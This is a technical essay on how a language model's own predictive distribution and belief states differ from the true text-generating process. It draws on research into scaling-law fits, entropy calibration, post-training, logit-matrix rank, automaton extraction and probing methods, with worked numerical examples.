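For example, suppose experts wrote half of the relevant documents in the corpus and open confidently 80% of the time, while other writers do so 40% of the time. Before the opening sentence, b_P gives "expert" a probability of 0.5, and a confident opening raises it to 0.667. Suppose tuning then rewards confident openings so strongly that every opening is confident. Under q*, the probability of "expert" is 0.667 from the beginning, and the opening sentence doesn't change it. The two beliefs therefore differ before that sentence and agree after it.

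Real training might not reach this optimum and might teach the model to open confidently no matter which kind of writer it is imitating. A confident opening would then be no evidence of expertise, and the model-relative belief would stay at 0.5 while b_P rose to 0.667. The penalty does little to prevent this, because if the later text reveals the kind of writer, the divergence from the pretrained model is 0.57 nats, compared with 0.51 at the optimum. A researcher who used the corpus as reference would conclude that the model had failed to update on its own sentence, even though that sentence gave no information about the writer under the model's own process.

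The reply therefore works better for text that people wrote than for text that the tuned model wrote. When a tuned model reads a user's document, we can reasonably ask whether its activations still track what the corpus implies about the author. When the model reads its own answer, b_P is computed as if a writer from the corpus had written that answer. The answer may also be in a format that is rare in the corpus, and then P gives little guidance even in principle.

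Post-training also breaks the argument for treating b_P and b_Q as interchangeable in small models, which relied on training that drives Q towards P. Wagner and Abend cite work by Li and colleagues that describes preference tuning as a shift from modelling the world to acting in it, which promotes planning but harms modelling. Finding b_P with a probe in a tuned model would show that information from pretraining survives, but failing to find it would not show that the model reasons badly, because training no longer rewarded the model for matching P.

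The pretrained model is a more precise reference for the effect of tuning. It defines a process that researchers can query on any text, and the penalty is computed relative to its distribution. Comparing its model-relative belief with the tuned model's would measure how tuning changed the belief, without having to decide what the true process behind natural text is.

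## How far a language model's own distribution departs from text

However a researcher defines P for natural text, the obvious way to check whether Q is close to it is to look at the model's loss. As with the small models, the average loss on text drawn from P, known as the cross-entropy, is the entropy of P plus the divergence of Q from P:

L = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q),

where each term is an average per token. Shai and colleagues could calculate H(P) for Mess3 and subtract it, but for natural text we observe only the sum. A loss of 2.15 nats could consist of 1.7 nats of entropy and 0.45 of divergence, or of 1.5 and 0.65.

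Even the smaller divergence is too large for the argument that worked for small models. At 0.45 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality allows an average total variation distance of up to 0.47 between the next-token distributions. Over five tokens, the bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible distance, so it is uninformative.

### What a loss can show

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that nobody can compute the divergence from a corpus alone, and that estimating the entropy of text requires asking humans. But people who guess the next word are imperfect predictors too. Estimating the entropy from text statistics is also difficult because the estimates converge extremely slowly, as *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes. A model's loss gives an upper bound on the entropy at each context length.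 *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses this bound to study how entropy falls as the context grows. A better model lowers the bound, but we can't tell how much further the bound could fall.

Scaling laws seem to offer a way out. They are curves fitted to the losses of models of different sizes, for example

L(N) = E + A/N^η,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the loss approaches E, the irreducible term. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets E as the entropy of the data "under plausible assumptions" about infinite data and compute.

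Quite different values of E can fit the same losses. Suppose models with 0.1, 1 and 10 billion parameters have losses of 3.12, 2.50 and 2.15 nats. With N in billions, the curve 1.7 + 0.8/N^0.25 gives these values, and 1.5 + 1.013/N^0.201 comes within 0.015 of each. The largest model's divergence from P is 0.45 nats if the first curve is right and 0.65 if the second is. More precise loss measurements could show which curve is right, but only if the loss keeps following a power law beyond the largest model anyone has trained.

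Real fits often have more free parameters than this. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the widely used method from the 2022 Chinchilla study of model and dataset size, which estimates E together with four other parameters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate that fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and found that the published parameters did not match the data they extracted from the study's plots. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but the original team probably ran fewer than 500.

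A fitted constant is not necessarily a theoretical minimum. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fits similar curves to networks that reconstruct another network's activations. A large enough network could do this perfectly, so the researchers expected no irreducible term, but the curves fitted substantially worse without one.

E is still useful for forecasting the loss of somewhat larger models, but it is an imprecise estimate of entropy. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, consider values from 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte for recent web text. For a model with a loss of 0.40 nats per byte, the divergence would then be between 0.066 and 0.140 nats per byte.

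Comparing two models avoids the problem because the entropy H(P) cancels. If their losses on the same text are 2.15 and 2.25, the second model is exactly 0.10 nats further from P.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the same cancellation to study groups of similar models, some of which differ only in their random seed. They average the models' log-probabilities, rescale so that the resulting probabilities sum to 1, and measure how far the loss of this pooled prediction falls below the models' average loss. The pooled prediction's divergence from P can't be negative, so the models' average divergence must be at least as large as this improvement. The improvement also measures how much the models disagree.

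Across the public model families tested, a tenfold increase in size reduces this disagreement by about 24% to 37%. The rest of the divergence, which the pooled prediction shares, falls faster, although its size depends on the assumed entropy. Disagreement is higher on specialised material such as chess games and Lean proofs, and it shrinks more slowly for hard-to-predict tokens. In pairs of Qwen models, it fell considerably over about the first 16 tokens of context, then changed little up to 32,768 tokens.

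If two models' predictions differ, at most one can match P, so b_Q must differ from b_P for at least one of them. These results suggest that the differences are largest in short contexts, in specialised text and where many continuations are plausible, and that they shrink slowly with scale. The results do not show the direction of the differences, because changing the random seed can shift predictions either way.

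Good calibration would not show that the belief states agree either. In a calibrated model, for example, tokens given a probability of 0.7 occur 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if it always uses each token's overall frequency as its probability. The b_Q of such a predictor stays the same whatever text it reads.

### Students of a known generator

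Making P a language model also avoids the problem of the unknown entropy. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a GPT-2-medium network from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and used it to generate an artificial language in which they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new GPT-2 models of several sizes and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on 1 million generated sentences and compared each model's probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 others.

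The students usually gave the test sentences too little probability. This had to be true on average, because the average shortfall in log-probability is the KL divergence, which is never negative. The error also grew faster than proportionally as sentences became rarer, which is the more informative result. Rare sentences tend to be long, so errors have more tokens over which to add up, but the errors on long sentences were larger than expected from the average error per token.

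LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability by making up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token each time. The students' probabilities were about right after a few edits and too high after more. The students also gave too much probability to random strings of tokens, but not to common sentences.

Because the students' distributions were too flat, the model-relative belief should move less than the data-relative one after rare but informative words. Suppose a rare word has a probability of 0.001 in hidden state A and 0.00001 in hidden state B, and the two states start out equally likely. Seeing the word raises the probability of A to 0.99. If the student adds 0.0001 to the word's probability in both states, seeing the word raises the probability of A only to 0.91. The effect on beliefs is an inference, since the experiment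 measured only sentence probabilities and the distortion may differ between states.

More data helped more than larger models did. Increasing the training set from 1 million to 30 million sentences lowered GPT-2-medium's validation perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) from 25.4 to 21.6, which reduced the loss by about 0.16 nats per token. GPT-2-large reached 21.3 on the same amount of data, only about 0.01 nats better. The underestimation eventually stopped shrinking for most of the distribution.

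GPT-2-medium's error on training sentences fell to almost zero by about the fifth pass through the data, for both common and rare sentences, but its error on new sentences remained. A researcher comparing b_P and b_Q should therefore use text the model has not trained on, because training text could make the two look closer than they generally are.

These models were small by current standards, and LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial language differed from a natural one. The generator had the same architecture as most of the students, which should have made it easier to imitate. The artificial language also probably had less structure than real text, and students did worse on more predictable versions of it, so real text might produce larger distortions.

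### Text the model writes itself

Another test works on natural text even when its entropy is unknown. If Q equals P, text sampled from the model has the same distribution as real text, so the model must have the same average loss on both. The average loss on its own samples is the entropy of Q, which researchers can estimate by generating text and recording the probability of each token. A difference between the two losses proves that Q differs from P.

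Braverman and colleagues ran this comparison on the leading models of 2019. They started from passages of real text, generated more than 500 continuations, and used the entropy after 700 generated words to estimate its long-run value. The table gives both quantities as perplexities.

| Model | Training text | On real text | On its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
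| LSTM with convolutional inputs | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

For GPT-2 the difference is 0.95 nats per token. Its training text was not public, so Braverman and colleagues used *New York Times* articles as real text, which could account for some of the difference. In their plots, however, the entropy rises steadily as the generated text gets longer, and a mismatch between the articles and the training text would not explain that rise.

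They describe an extreme case that shows how a good predictor can produce such disorder. Suppose a model predicts exactly like P, except that at every step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. Its loss on real text is about 0.001 nats per word above the minimum, yet about half of the texts it generates will have switched to random words within 700 words.

The model has a hidden state, "switched", that P lacks. On ordinary text, b_Q gives this state almost no probability. But if a garbled word appears with probability 10⁻¹⁰ under P, and the model draws its random words from a vocabulary of 50,000, b_Q gives "switched" a probability of 99.5% after that one word and predicts nonsense from then on. If under P such words are isolated typing errors, b_P barely changes and still predicts normal text. The two beliefs can therefore be almost identical on nearly all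 real text but very different after a single error.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer and much larger models. It calls a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its loss on human text. The paper tested base models (models without instruction tuning) from four families: Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 from 1 to 70 billion, Llama 2 from 7 to 70 billion, and Pythia from 410 million to 12 billion. Given 128 tokens of human-written context, each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens.

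The entropy of the generated text was again higher than the loss on human text, and the gap grew with length. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from one position to the next. A longer context is therefore a problem for these models only when it contains their own errors.

How much the gap narrows with model size depends on the kind of text and the model family. On Wikipedia and stories, the gap hardly changed with size for the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia. For the newer ones, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, it was about 26% smaller in a model ten times as large. On code, the same increase in size narrowed the gap by about 37% for the older families and 55% for the newer ones.

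Cao and colleagues explain the contrast with a simplified model in which generation derails after any token that appeared only once in training. If the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token falls with the number of training tokens m as m^(1/α − 1). For their text datasets, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely reduces this chance. For code, α is 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. The measured exponents roughly match these predictions, but three datasets are a small sample, and among the model families tested, only Pythia's developers have published their training details.

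A model can have too much entropy on average and still be far too certain in some contexts. Among Qwen2.5-14B's Wikipedia continuations, those with the highest entropy were incoherent, while those with the lowest were repetitive or copied training text.

The results suggest that b_Q differs from b_P in long passages of generated text, where b_Q should more often favour states in which the text has become disorderly. But an entropy gap does not show where Q goes wrong. Q could make a small error early on and then continue the garbled text just as P would, because real documents that start out garbled often stay that way. In that case b_P and b_Q would agree after the error, and Q's only fault would be making such errors too often. Deciding between these explanations would require P's predictions after the same garbled text, which nobody knows for natural text.

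A gap of zero does not show that the distributions match. A predictor that uses only overall token frequencies also has no gap. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, can close the gap too, but Cao and colleagues found that this raised the loss on human text, so it moved Q further from P. They prove that one could, in principle, remove the gap without raising the loss, given accurate predictions of the entropy of the text that would follow each candidate token. Their procedure is too slow to use in practice.

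### How post-training changes the output

Post-training no longer optimizes a model to match a corpus. In most of the families that Cao and colleagues tested, instruction-tuned models had lower entropy than their base versions and a higher loss on human text. Since the entropy of the human text is the same for both versions, the increase in loss is entirely due to greater divergence from P. In the largest tuned models, the entropy fell below the loss, which is the opposite of the error in base models.

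Scale does not clearly help. In Qwen2.5, tuning changed larger models more than smaller ones, but this pattern did not hold across model families. In Llama 3, tuning seemed to increase the calibration error, and the researchers suspect that a problem with the tokenizer settings caused this.

Other studies measure how much a model's answers vary (their diversity) without comparing them to the probabilities of human text. The results depend on what counts as variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) collects several of these studies. In one, Guo and colleagues found that instruction tuning tended to make word choice more varied but sentence structure and meaning less varied. In another, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models wrote programs with less varied wording and syntax but more varied behavior, mainly because more of the programs were valid.

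Guo and colleagues' result is a reason not to judge a change in belief by next-token entropy alone. If a tuned model's possible answers share one meaning but vary in wording, its next-token distribution can be broad while its predictive state is narrow. Before the answer begins, b_Q should then contain less uncertainty than b_P about what the answer will say. If a person wrote the answer and took an unusual position, b_Q has to change more than b_P.

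The training method alone does not determine how large these changes are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three parallel versions of the open model Olmo 3 through their post-training stages, using 13 models, 15 tasks and four measures of diversity. The same method had different effects on diversity depending on the training data. The researchers also found that the loss of diversity came from the weights rather than from having the model write out its reasoning before answering, so changing the format of the answer would not restore the base model's distribution. To compute b_Q for a tuned model, a researcher therefore has to query that model, since neither its base version nor another model tuned by the same method is a safe substitute.

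## Working out the target from the model's own predictions

To compute a model-relative belief, a researcher needs a workable description of Q and can get one from the model's output. One pass of the model over a page of text and the sentence that follows gives the sentence's exact probability under Q, whereas nobody can look up its probability under P. The researcher can do this for any history and any continuation.

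### Recovering the 0.7

Here is a small part of Singh and colleagues' table of histories and continuations, filled in for the two-state model. The model assumes a persistence of 0.7, but the true value is 0.9. Suppose a researcher sees only the outputs in this table and wants to work out which persistence the model assumes.

| History | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the next two tokens are 11 |
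|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5000 | 0.2860 |
| 1 | 0.5720 | 0.3364 |
| 0 | 0.4280 | 0.2356 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.4554 | 0.2548 |

From the first row to the second, the chance of a 1 rises by 0.072 and the chance of 11 rises by 0.0504. The ratio is 0.0504/0.072 = 0.7, and every other pair of rows gives the same ratio apart from rounding. To see why, let b be the model's belief in state A after history h, and s the persistence it assumes. Then

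Q(1 | h) = 0.2 + 0.6b

Q(11 | h) = 0.16 − 0.12s + 0.6sb.

Any change in b changes the probability of 11 by s times as much as it changes the probability of a 1. For the true process, the probability of a 1 is 0.500 after the first history and 0.644 after the second, a difference of 0.144. The probability of 11 is 0.322 after the first and 0.4516 after the second, a difference of 0.1296. The ratio of the two differences gives s = 0.9.

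This shortcut assumes that the two states' probabilities of emitting a 1 sum to 1, as they do here (0.8 + 0.2). In general, the ratio is s times that sum. Comparing predictions for the token after next avoids the assumption. The chance that this token is a 1, whatever comes in between, is 0.500 with no history and 0.5288 after a 1. Dividing this rise of 0.0288 by the next token's rise of 0.072 gives 0.4, which is the fraction of a belief's deviation from its long-run value that remains after one step of the process. If both states persist equally, that fraction is 2s − 1, so s is again 0.7.

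The 0.4 is a property of Q and is the same in any linear coordinates. The 0.7 also depends on describing Q with two equally persistent states, since persistences of 0.8 and 0.6 would also give 0.4. Other entries in the table can test this description. Here two different comparisons give the same s, which might not have happened if the description were wrong.

Once the researcher has s, they can run the belief update on any text to get b_Q. Probing for b_Q instead of b_P makes a visible difference. Suppose a network stores b_Q perfectly and is tested on the eight possible three-token texts, weighted by their true probabilities. A linear probe would reach an R² of 1 for b_Q but 0.89 for b_P, and a researcher who probed only for b_P might attribute the missing 0.11 to noise.

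### What the rank bounds

A real model's table has no known formula, but its rank can still limit what kind of process Q is. Singh and colleagues prove that an HMM with k hidden states cannot generate a table of rank greater than k. In the factoring D = BU, U has only one row per hidden state, so the rows of D span at most k dimensions. If a researcher finds 50 linearly independent rows in Q's table, no HMM with fewer than 50 states can generate Q.

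In the other direction, k suitable columns are enough to predict from a table of rank k, and for the two-state model the state can be the pair (p₁, p₀), the probabilities that the next token is 1 and 0. Two more columns follow from these:

Q(11 | h) = 0.636p₁ − 0.064p₀

Q(10 | h) = 0.364p₁ + 0.064p₀.

When a 1 arrives, dividing both by p₁ gives the new state. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the formulas give 0.286 and 0.214, and dividing gives (0.572, 0.428). A 0 works the same way with the roles swapped. Singh and colleagues call this a linear predictive state representation and show that it is equivalent to the observable operator model (OOM). Like generalised HMMs, both allow negative entries, such as the −0.064 above.

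The smallest OOM is a convenient target for a linear probe because the researcher doesn't have to choose between versions of it. *Process Dimension of Classical and Non-Commutative Processes* (2011) states that it is unique up to isomorphism, meaning any two versions differ only by an invertible linear map. A linear probe that recovers one version exactly can therefore recover them all.

But it may not be a belief state. *Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2019) gives Jaeger's geometric criterion for when an OOM has an equivalent finite HMM. The starting states from which the OOM never produces a negative probability form a cone, and an equivalent finite HMM exists exactly when finitely many vectors generate that cone. Roughly, the edges of a flat-sided cone can serve as hidden states, while a round cone would need infinitely many.

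The same paper describes a practical difficulty called the negative probability problem. A researcher who estimates the matrices from an imperfect table cannot generally tell whether they will give some long text a negative probability.

A finite part of the table also doesn't determine the full rank. *Implementation and Learning of Quantum Hidden Markov Models* (2022) notes that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary process, whether the rank is finite. If we already know that an HMM with n states generates the process, the probabilities of all strings of up to 2n − 1 tokens determine the process. With two states and a vocabulary of two tokens, there are eight strings of the maximum length, three, but with three states and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ strings of the maximum length, five.

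If a language model reads only the last n tokens, its table has at most one distinct row for each string of n tokens, so the rank is finite. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a two-token memory allows ten billion rows. It is more useful to ask how small a table can approximate Q's to a given accuracy.

Rank is also a poor guide to how many numbers a network must store, because it counts only linear dimensions. Singh and colleagues cite the example of a ring of k bits, where an observer sees only one bit and can flip it or rotate the ring either way. A linear rule needs 2ᵏ numbers to make predictions, but a nonlinear rule needs only k + 1. For ten bits, that is 1,024 numbers versus 11. Because a network has nonlinear layers, it could use the smaller representation, as transformers with factored beliefs do.

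### The table for real language models

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured approximate rank in five open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters: two sizes of OLMo, plus Llama, Gemma and Mamba. (Mamba is not a transformer.) Their table differs from the one above. Each column is a pair consisting of a future f and a single token z, and the entry is the model's logit for z after it has read the history h followed by f:

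L(z | h, f) = log Q(z | h, f) − the average of log Q(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′.

The researchers insert the future f themselves, so the entry does not depend on how likely f was. They call the table the extended logit matrix.

To fill the table, the researchers drew up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from a dataset, usually Wikipedia. They took windows of 200 characters and cut each at a random point between 50 and 200 characters. Some windows supplied a history and others a future. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the full table would have 10¹³ entries, so for each future they kept only the 50 tokens with the highest probability under the model after that future alone, which leaves about 5 billion entries.

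Because histories and futures come from different windows, most of the combined texts change subject abruptly, and all of them are short. The results therefore describe Q mainly after contexts of a few dozen words that nobody would write, and they cannot show any dependence that spans pages.

The table's singular values measure its approximate rank. They give the sizes of its independent components, from largest to smallest. Keeping only the r largest components gives the rank-r approximation with the least squared error. In all the trained models, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for OLMo-7b.

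Golowich and colleagues prove that if the exponent α is above 1/2, a table of any size can be approximated to any desired relative accuracy with a rank that depends on the accuracy but not on the table's size, while below 1/2 the required rank grows in proportion to the table. The exponent stayed nearly the same when they cut the table down to a sixteenth of its entries, so they expect the law to hold for much larger tables. But they also remark that the fitted α tends to fall slightly as the table grows, perhaps because the first few singular values have less influence on the fit. It would not have to fall far to reach 1/2, so the extrapolation has little margin for error.

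Even if it holds, "low rank" does not mean that a small number of dimensions captures nearly everything. With α = 0.536, the bound on the relative error shrinks as r^(−0.036), so halving the bound would take more than 200 million times the rank. In a follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) measured the average absolute error in the logits of OLMo2-1b and found that it falls as about r^(−0.1). At that rate, going from rank 5 to rank 500 removes only 37% of the error. On this evidence, Q has no natural number of dimensions, and a researcher who wants a target with 50 or 500 has to decide how much error to accept.

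The low-rank structure is still real, since a table of independent random numbers has singular values of similar size and no good low-rank approximation. The linear output layer limits the rank of a table of next-token logits to the length of the final activation vector, but this limit does not explain the structure of an extended table. An extended table joins many such blocks, one for each future, and its rank could in principle grow exponentially with the length of the text.

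Training produces the structure. OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374 before its first training step. Golowich and colleagues tracked one table of about 4,000 histories and futures through pretraining. The KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of a low-rank approximation fell sharply near the start, then rose slowly to its final value. Perhaps Q first becomes a simple process and later acquires detail that a few dimensions cannot hold, but Golowich and colleagues leave the explanation open.

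Their test of generated text bears more directly on predictive states. They took 50 Wikipedia passages and wrote each passage's row as a weighted combination of the rows of 40,000 other histories, fitting the weights on 10,000 futures. To generate text after a passage, they combined the logits of the other histories with the same weights, and repeated this for 15 tokens. The resulting predictions were closer to OLMo-1b's full-context predictions than were the predictions OLMo-1b made from only the last five tokens. Weights fitted on next-token logits alone worked well for the first generated token and much worse for later ones. The low-rank coordinates therefore capture information about Q's longer continuations that next-token logits alone did not determine.

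### A compact state that is not a belief

Golowich and colleagues also prove which processes have an exact low-rank logit table. They are the input-switched affine networks (ISANs), a simple kind of recurrent network that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017. An ISAN keeps a vector x of d numbers. It draws the next token from softmax(Bx), where softmax exponentiates the entries and rescales them to sum to 1, and then multiplies x by a matrix that depends on the token:

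x′ = A(z) x.

If the matrices can also change between positions, a model over fixed-length texts can be written in this form with d numbers if and only if its logit tables have rank at most d at every position.

An ISAN's update resembles the belief update in that each token has its own matrix. But an HMM's probabilities are linear in its state, whereas in an ISAN the log probabilities are linear in the state. The matrix of probabilities can therefore have low rank when the matrix of their logarithms does not, and vice versa.

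Suppose a model of binary text sets the log-odds of a 1 to 0.1d, where d is the number of 1s so far minus the number of 0s. After history h and inserted future f, the log-odds are 0.1d(h) + 0.1d(f), so the logit table has rank 2. The probability of a run of k 1s after h, however, is a product of k factors, each a nonlinear function of d(h), and each extra factor produces a column that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones. The probability table therefore has infinite rank, and by the bound of Singh and colleagues no finite HMM generates this process, even though d alone is enough to predict it.

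The two-state model shows the reverse. Its probability table has rank 2, but its logit table has rank at least 3, because the histories "none", 0 and 1 give three linearly independent rows over the futures "none", 1 and 11.

A low logit rank therefore gives a compact state for Q that one can look for in a network. It does not give a belief over finitely many hidden states, so the state's coordinates should not be read as probabilities that something is the case. Logits do have the practical advantage that softmax turns any vector into valid probabilities, so the negative probability problem cannot arise.

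In their follow-up, Golowich and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a model of low logit rank by querying its logits. The algorithm's guarantee requires the error to shrink with rank much faster than the measured r^(−0.1). They nevertheless ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a small model of children's stories, and learned a model of rank 4,000. One story from the learned model includes the sentence "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". Short stretches of the sentence read as English but the whole doesn't make sense, which gives some idea of what the rank-4,000 model fails to capture.

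### Comparing histories by sampling what follows

A researcher who only wants to know whether two histories put a model in similar predictive states can skip the table. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, sample 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens after each of two texts u and v. They then compute how likely the model finds all 40 after u and after v. The distance between the texts is the average of

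| (1/m) log [Q(t | u) / Q(t | v)] |

over the sampled continuations t, where m is the length of t in tokens. If the two predictive states are the same, every term is zero.

They compared these distances with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. For the model Falcon-7B, the average rank correlation over seven benchmarks was 0.657. Comparing the distributions of only the next token gave 0.224. The next token does poorly because "The" is a likely next word after a complete sentence, whatever the sentence was about. The next-token baseline also used a different measure of distance, cosine similarity, which may account for some of the gap.

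Agreement with human ratings is only a rough check on a method for finding predictive states, because these states include much that people would not call meaning. "The dog ate the bone" means the same to a reader with or without a full stop, but the two versions are different predictive states, since a capital letter is likely to follow only the one with the full stop. Such differences make meanings harder to compare, and adding missing full stops raised Falcon-7B's average from 0.601 to 0.657.

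The method takes a lot of computation because each new pair of texts needs new samples. Liu and colleagues tried using a fixed set of continuations for all pairs, which means choosing the columns of the table in advance. On one benchmark's validation data, the correlation fell from 0.747 to 0.494 with 20 fixed continuations and to 0.533 with 40. A continuation that suits one text is often nearly impossible after another, and its probability then gives little information about either text.

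Samples also miss rare differences. Suppose two histories lead to different answers to a certain question, and the question appears in 1% of continuations after either one. There is a 67% chance that none of forty samples contains the question, in which case the two histories would look equivalent. A researcher who suspects a particular difference can insert the question deliberately, but this only helps with differences someone has thought of.

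### Extracting an automaton

The most readable description of Q would be a diagram of states with an arrow for each token. Researchers have long extracted such diagrams from recurrent networks, and *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) extends the approach to transformers that process formal languages. It extracts a deterministic finite automaton, which has finitely many states and exactly one next state for each pair of state and token.

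They rely on L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* also builds a table of histories by futures, but its entries are only yes or no, depending on whether the combined string belongs to the language. Histories with identical rows become one state. L* then proposes an automaton, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a string that the automaton misclassifies. L* uses that string to add rows or columns to the table.

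No such teacher exists for a neural network, because nobody can compare the network with an automaton on every string. A researcher can instead compare them on a random sample. If they agree on all 10,000 strings in a sample, they are unlikely to disagree on more than about 0.03% of strings drawn the same way, but they may disagree more often on strings drawn differently.

Probabilities are a further difficulty because they must be turned into yes-or-no answers or sorted into bins. In the two-state model, the chance of a 1 takes infinitely many values between about 0.41 and 0.59. Rounding to two decimals leaves at most 19. But the chance rounds to 0.59 after the history 11 and also after 1011, and if a 0 comes next, it becomes 0.46 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. A deterministic automaton must either split the 0.59 state or get one of the two later values wrong. Splitting states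 for greater accuracy makes the diagram grow without limit, although two numbers and a short formula describe the process exactly.

Zhang and colleagues describe the transformer as a black box but also track its internal representations. That may make extraction easier, but the resulting automaton then reflects those representations as well as Q. Finding its states in the same activations later would be weaker evidence than finding states derived from outputs alone.

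### Is the target circular?

A version of that worry applies to every target in this section, because the network's activations produce Q. If a researcher derives a target from Q, finding it in the activations may be guaranteed.

A linear probe for the next-token logits is guaranteed to score perfectly on the final layer, even in a network with random weights, because it can copy the output layer's linear map. The belief in the two-state model is little better as a target. It is linear in the chance of a 1, and when that chance is between 0.41 and 0.59, its log-odds stay within about 1% of a straight line. A linear probe for b_Q on the final layer would therefore succeed on any network with these outputs, however the network computed them.

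Longer futures make the test harder to pass only if the next-token distribution does not already determine them. It determines them in the two-state model, where Q(11 | h) is always 0.7 Q(1 | h) − 0.064. In the Zero-One-Random process, the histories 10 and 01 share a next-token distribution but differ on the token after that. A transformer need not keep this difference in its latest activation vector, so finding it there would be informative. The generation test of Golowich and colleagues suggests that ordinary language models also have predictions about longer futures that their next-token logits do not determine.

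One might then regress the longer-range predictions on the next-token logits and test whether the activations predict them better. This control fails on the final layer of a large model. With 100,000 logits and a vector of 4,096 numbers, a linear map can usually recover the vector from the logits, so the two contain the same information. Using only the logits of tokens with appreciable probability partly fixes this.

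Probing an earlier layer is a better option. A vector halfway through the network does not determine the output by itself, because later layers still add information from other positions. If a probe recovers b_Q there, the network has computed b_Q, or something linearly equivalent, before producing its prediction. As with early checkpoints, the researcher should also run the probe on the untrained network.

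The held-out histories should include texts of a different kind from those used for fitting. A researcher can also hold out futures, to check that the target depends more on Q than on which futures the researcher chose. Golowich and colleagues shuffled all the tokens among their futures, which turned the futures into nonsense, and rebuilt the table for OLMo-1b. The main directions of variation among histories overlapped far more between the original and rebuilt tables than random directions would, so a state derived from one set of futures can carry over to a very different set.

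As with any probe, an intervention is needed to show that the network uses the state. The most informative intervention swaps the activations of two histories that have the same next-token distribution. In a network trained on Zero-One-Random, replacing the activations after 10 with those after 01 should leave the predicted chance that the next token is 1 at 1/2, and lower the predicted chance that the token after it is 1 from 3/4 to 0. If the swapped activations contained only a next-token prediction, neither chance would change. A null result is harder to interpret, because the network might store the state at several positions or recompute it from the tokens.

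### Fitting a subject's model before looking in its brain

Neuroscientists face the same problem with animals, whose beliefs about a task may be wrong in ways the experimenter did not intend. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method called inverse rational control, which assumes that the animal acts rationally given its own, possibly mistaken, model of the task. The researcher finds the model and reward function that make the observed actions most probable, uses them to compute what the animal would have believed at each moment, and looks for those beliefs in its neural activity.

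This is the order of steps used above for the two-state model, with actions in place of token probabilities. Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents that performed a foraging task suboptimally. Because they had built the agents, they could check the results, and the method recovered both the internal models and the reward functions. The test shows that the procedure can work when its assumptions hold, but not that it works on a living brain.

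A language model is in some ways easier to study than an animal, which reveals one choice at a time. The model gives a probability for every token, and those probabilities define Q, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate a reward function.

Wu and colleagues also study how the neural representation changes as beliefs update, which suggests another answer to the circularity objection. Suppose a probe decodes a belief of 0.65 from the activations when b_Q is 0.62. If the network computes its next belief from the current one, part of that error should reappear after the next token, by the amount the update rule predicts with s = 0.7. If the network recomputes everything from the text, or the error was only noise in the probe, the error should not reappear. Two networks with identical outputs could differ on this test, so Q alone does not determine the result.

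Nobody knows which candidate family to fit to a language model's predictions of ordinary text. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, knew the task and had to estimate only the subject's version of it, just as only s is unknown in the two-state example. A fitting procedure will return its best parameters even when the family is wrong, but the researcher can partly check the family by fitting the model to some columns of the table and predicting the others. For instance, if a network behaved as if every state lasted exactly three tokens, one value of s might match the first two columns but would fail on longer runs.

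## Large models tested on data from a known process

Researchers can avoid guessing which family of processes to fit by giving a large model text from a process they wrote. They then know P exactly, but the model's training never pushed Q towards this P, so the two belief states may differ. None of the experiments below computed a belief from the model's own predictions, though one came close.

### Forty processes in a prompt

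Balcells and colleagues gave six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families prompts that consisted only of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q ...". Each prompt came from one of 40 HMMs, ten from each of four families. One family was Mess3, and the researchers designed the other three (Arch, Wing and Strata) for the study, so the models had probably never seen text from those three. They chose parameter values in a range where *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) had reported that open models predict almost optimally, so the results may not extend to harder HMMs.

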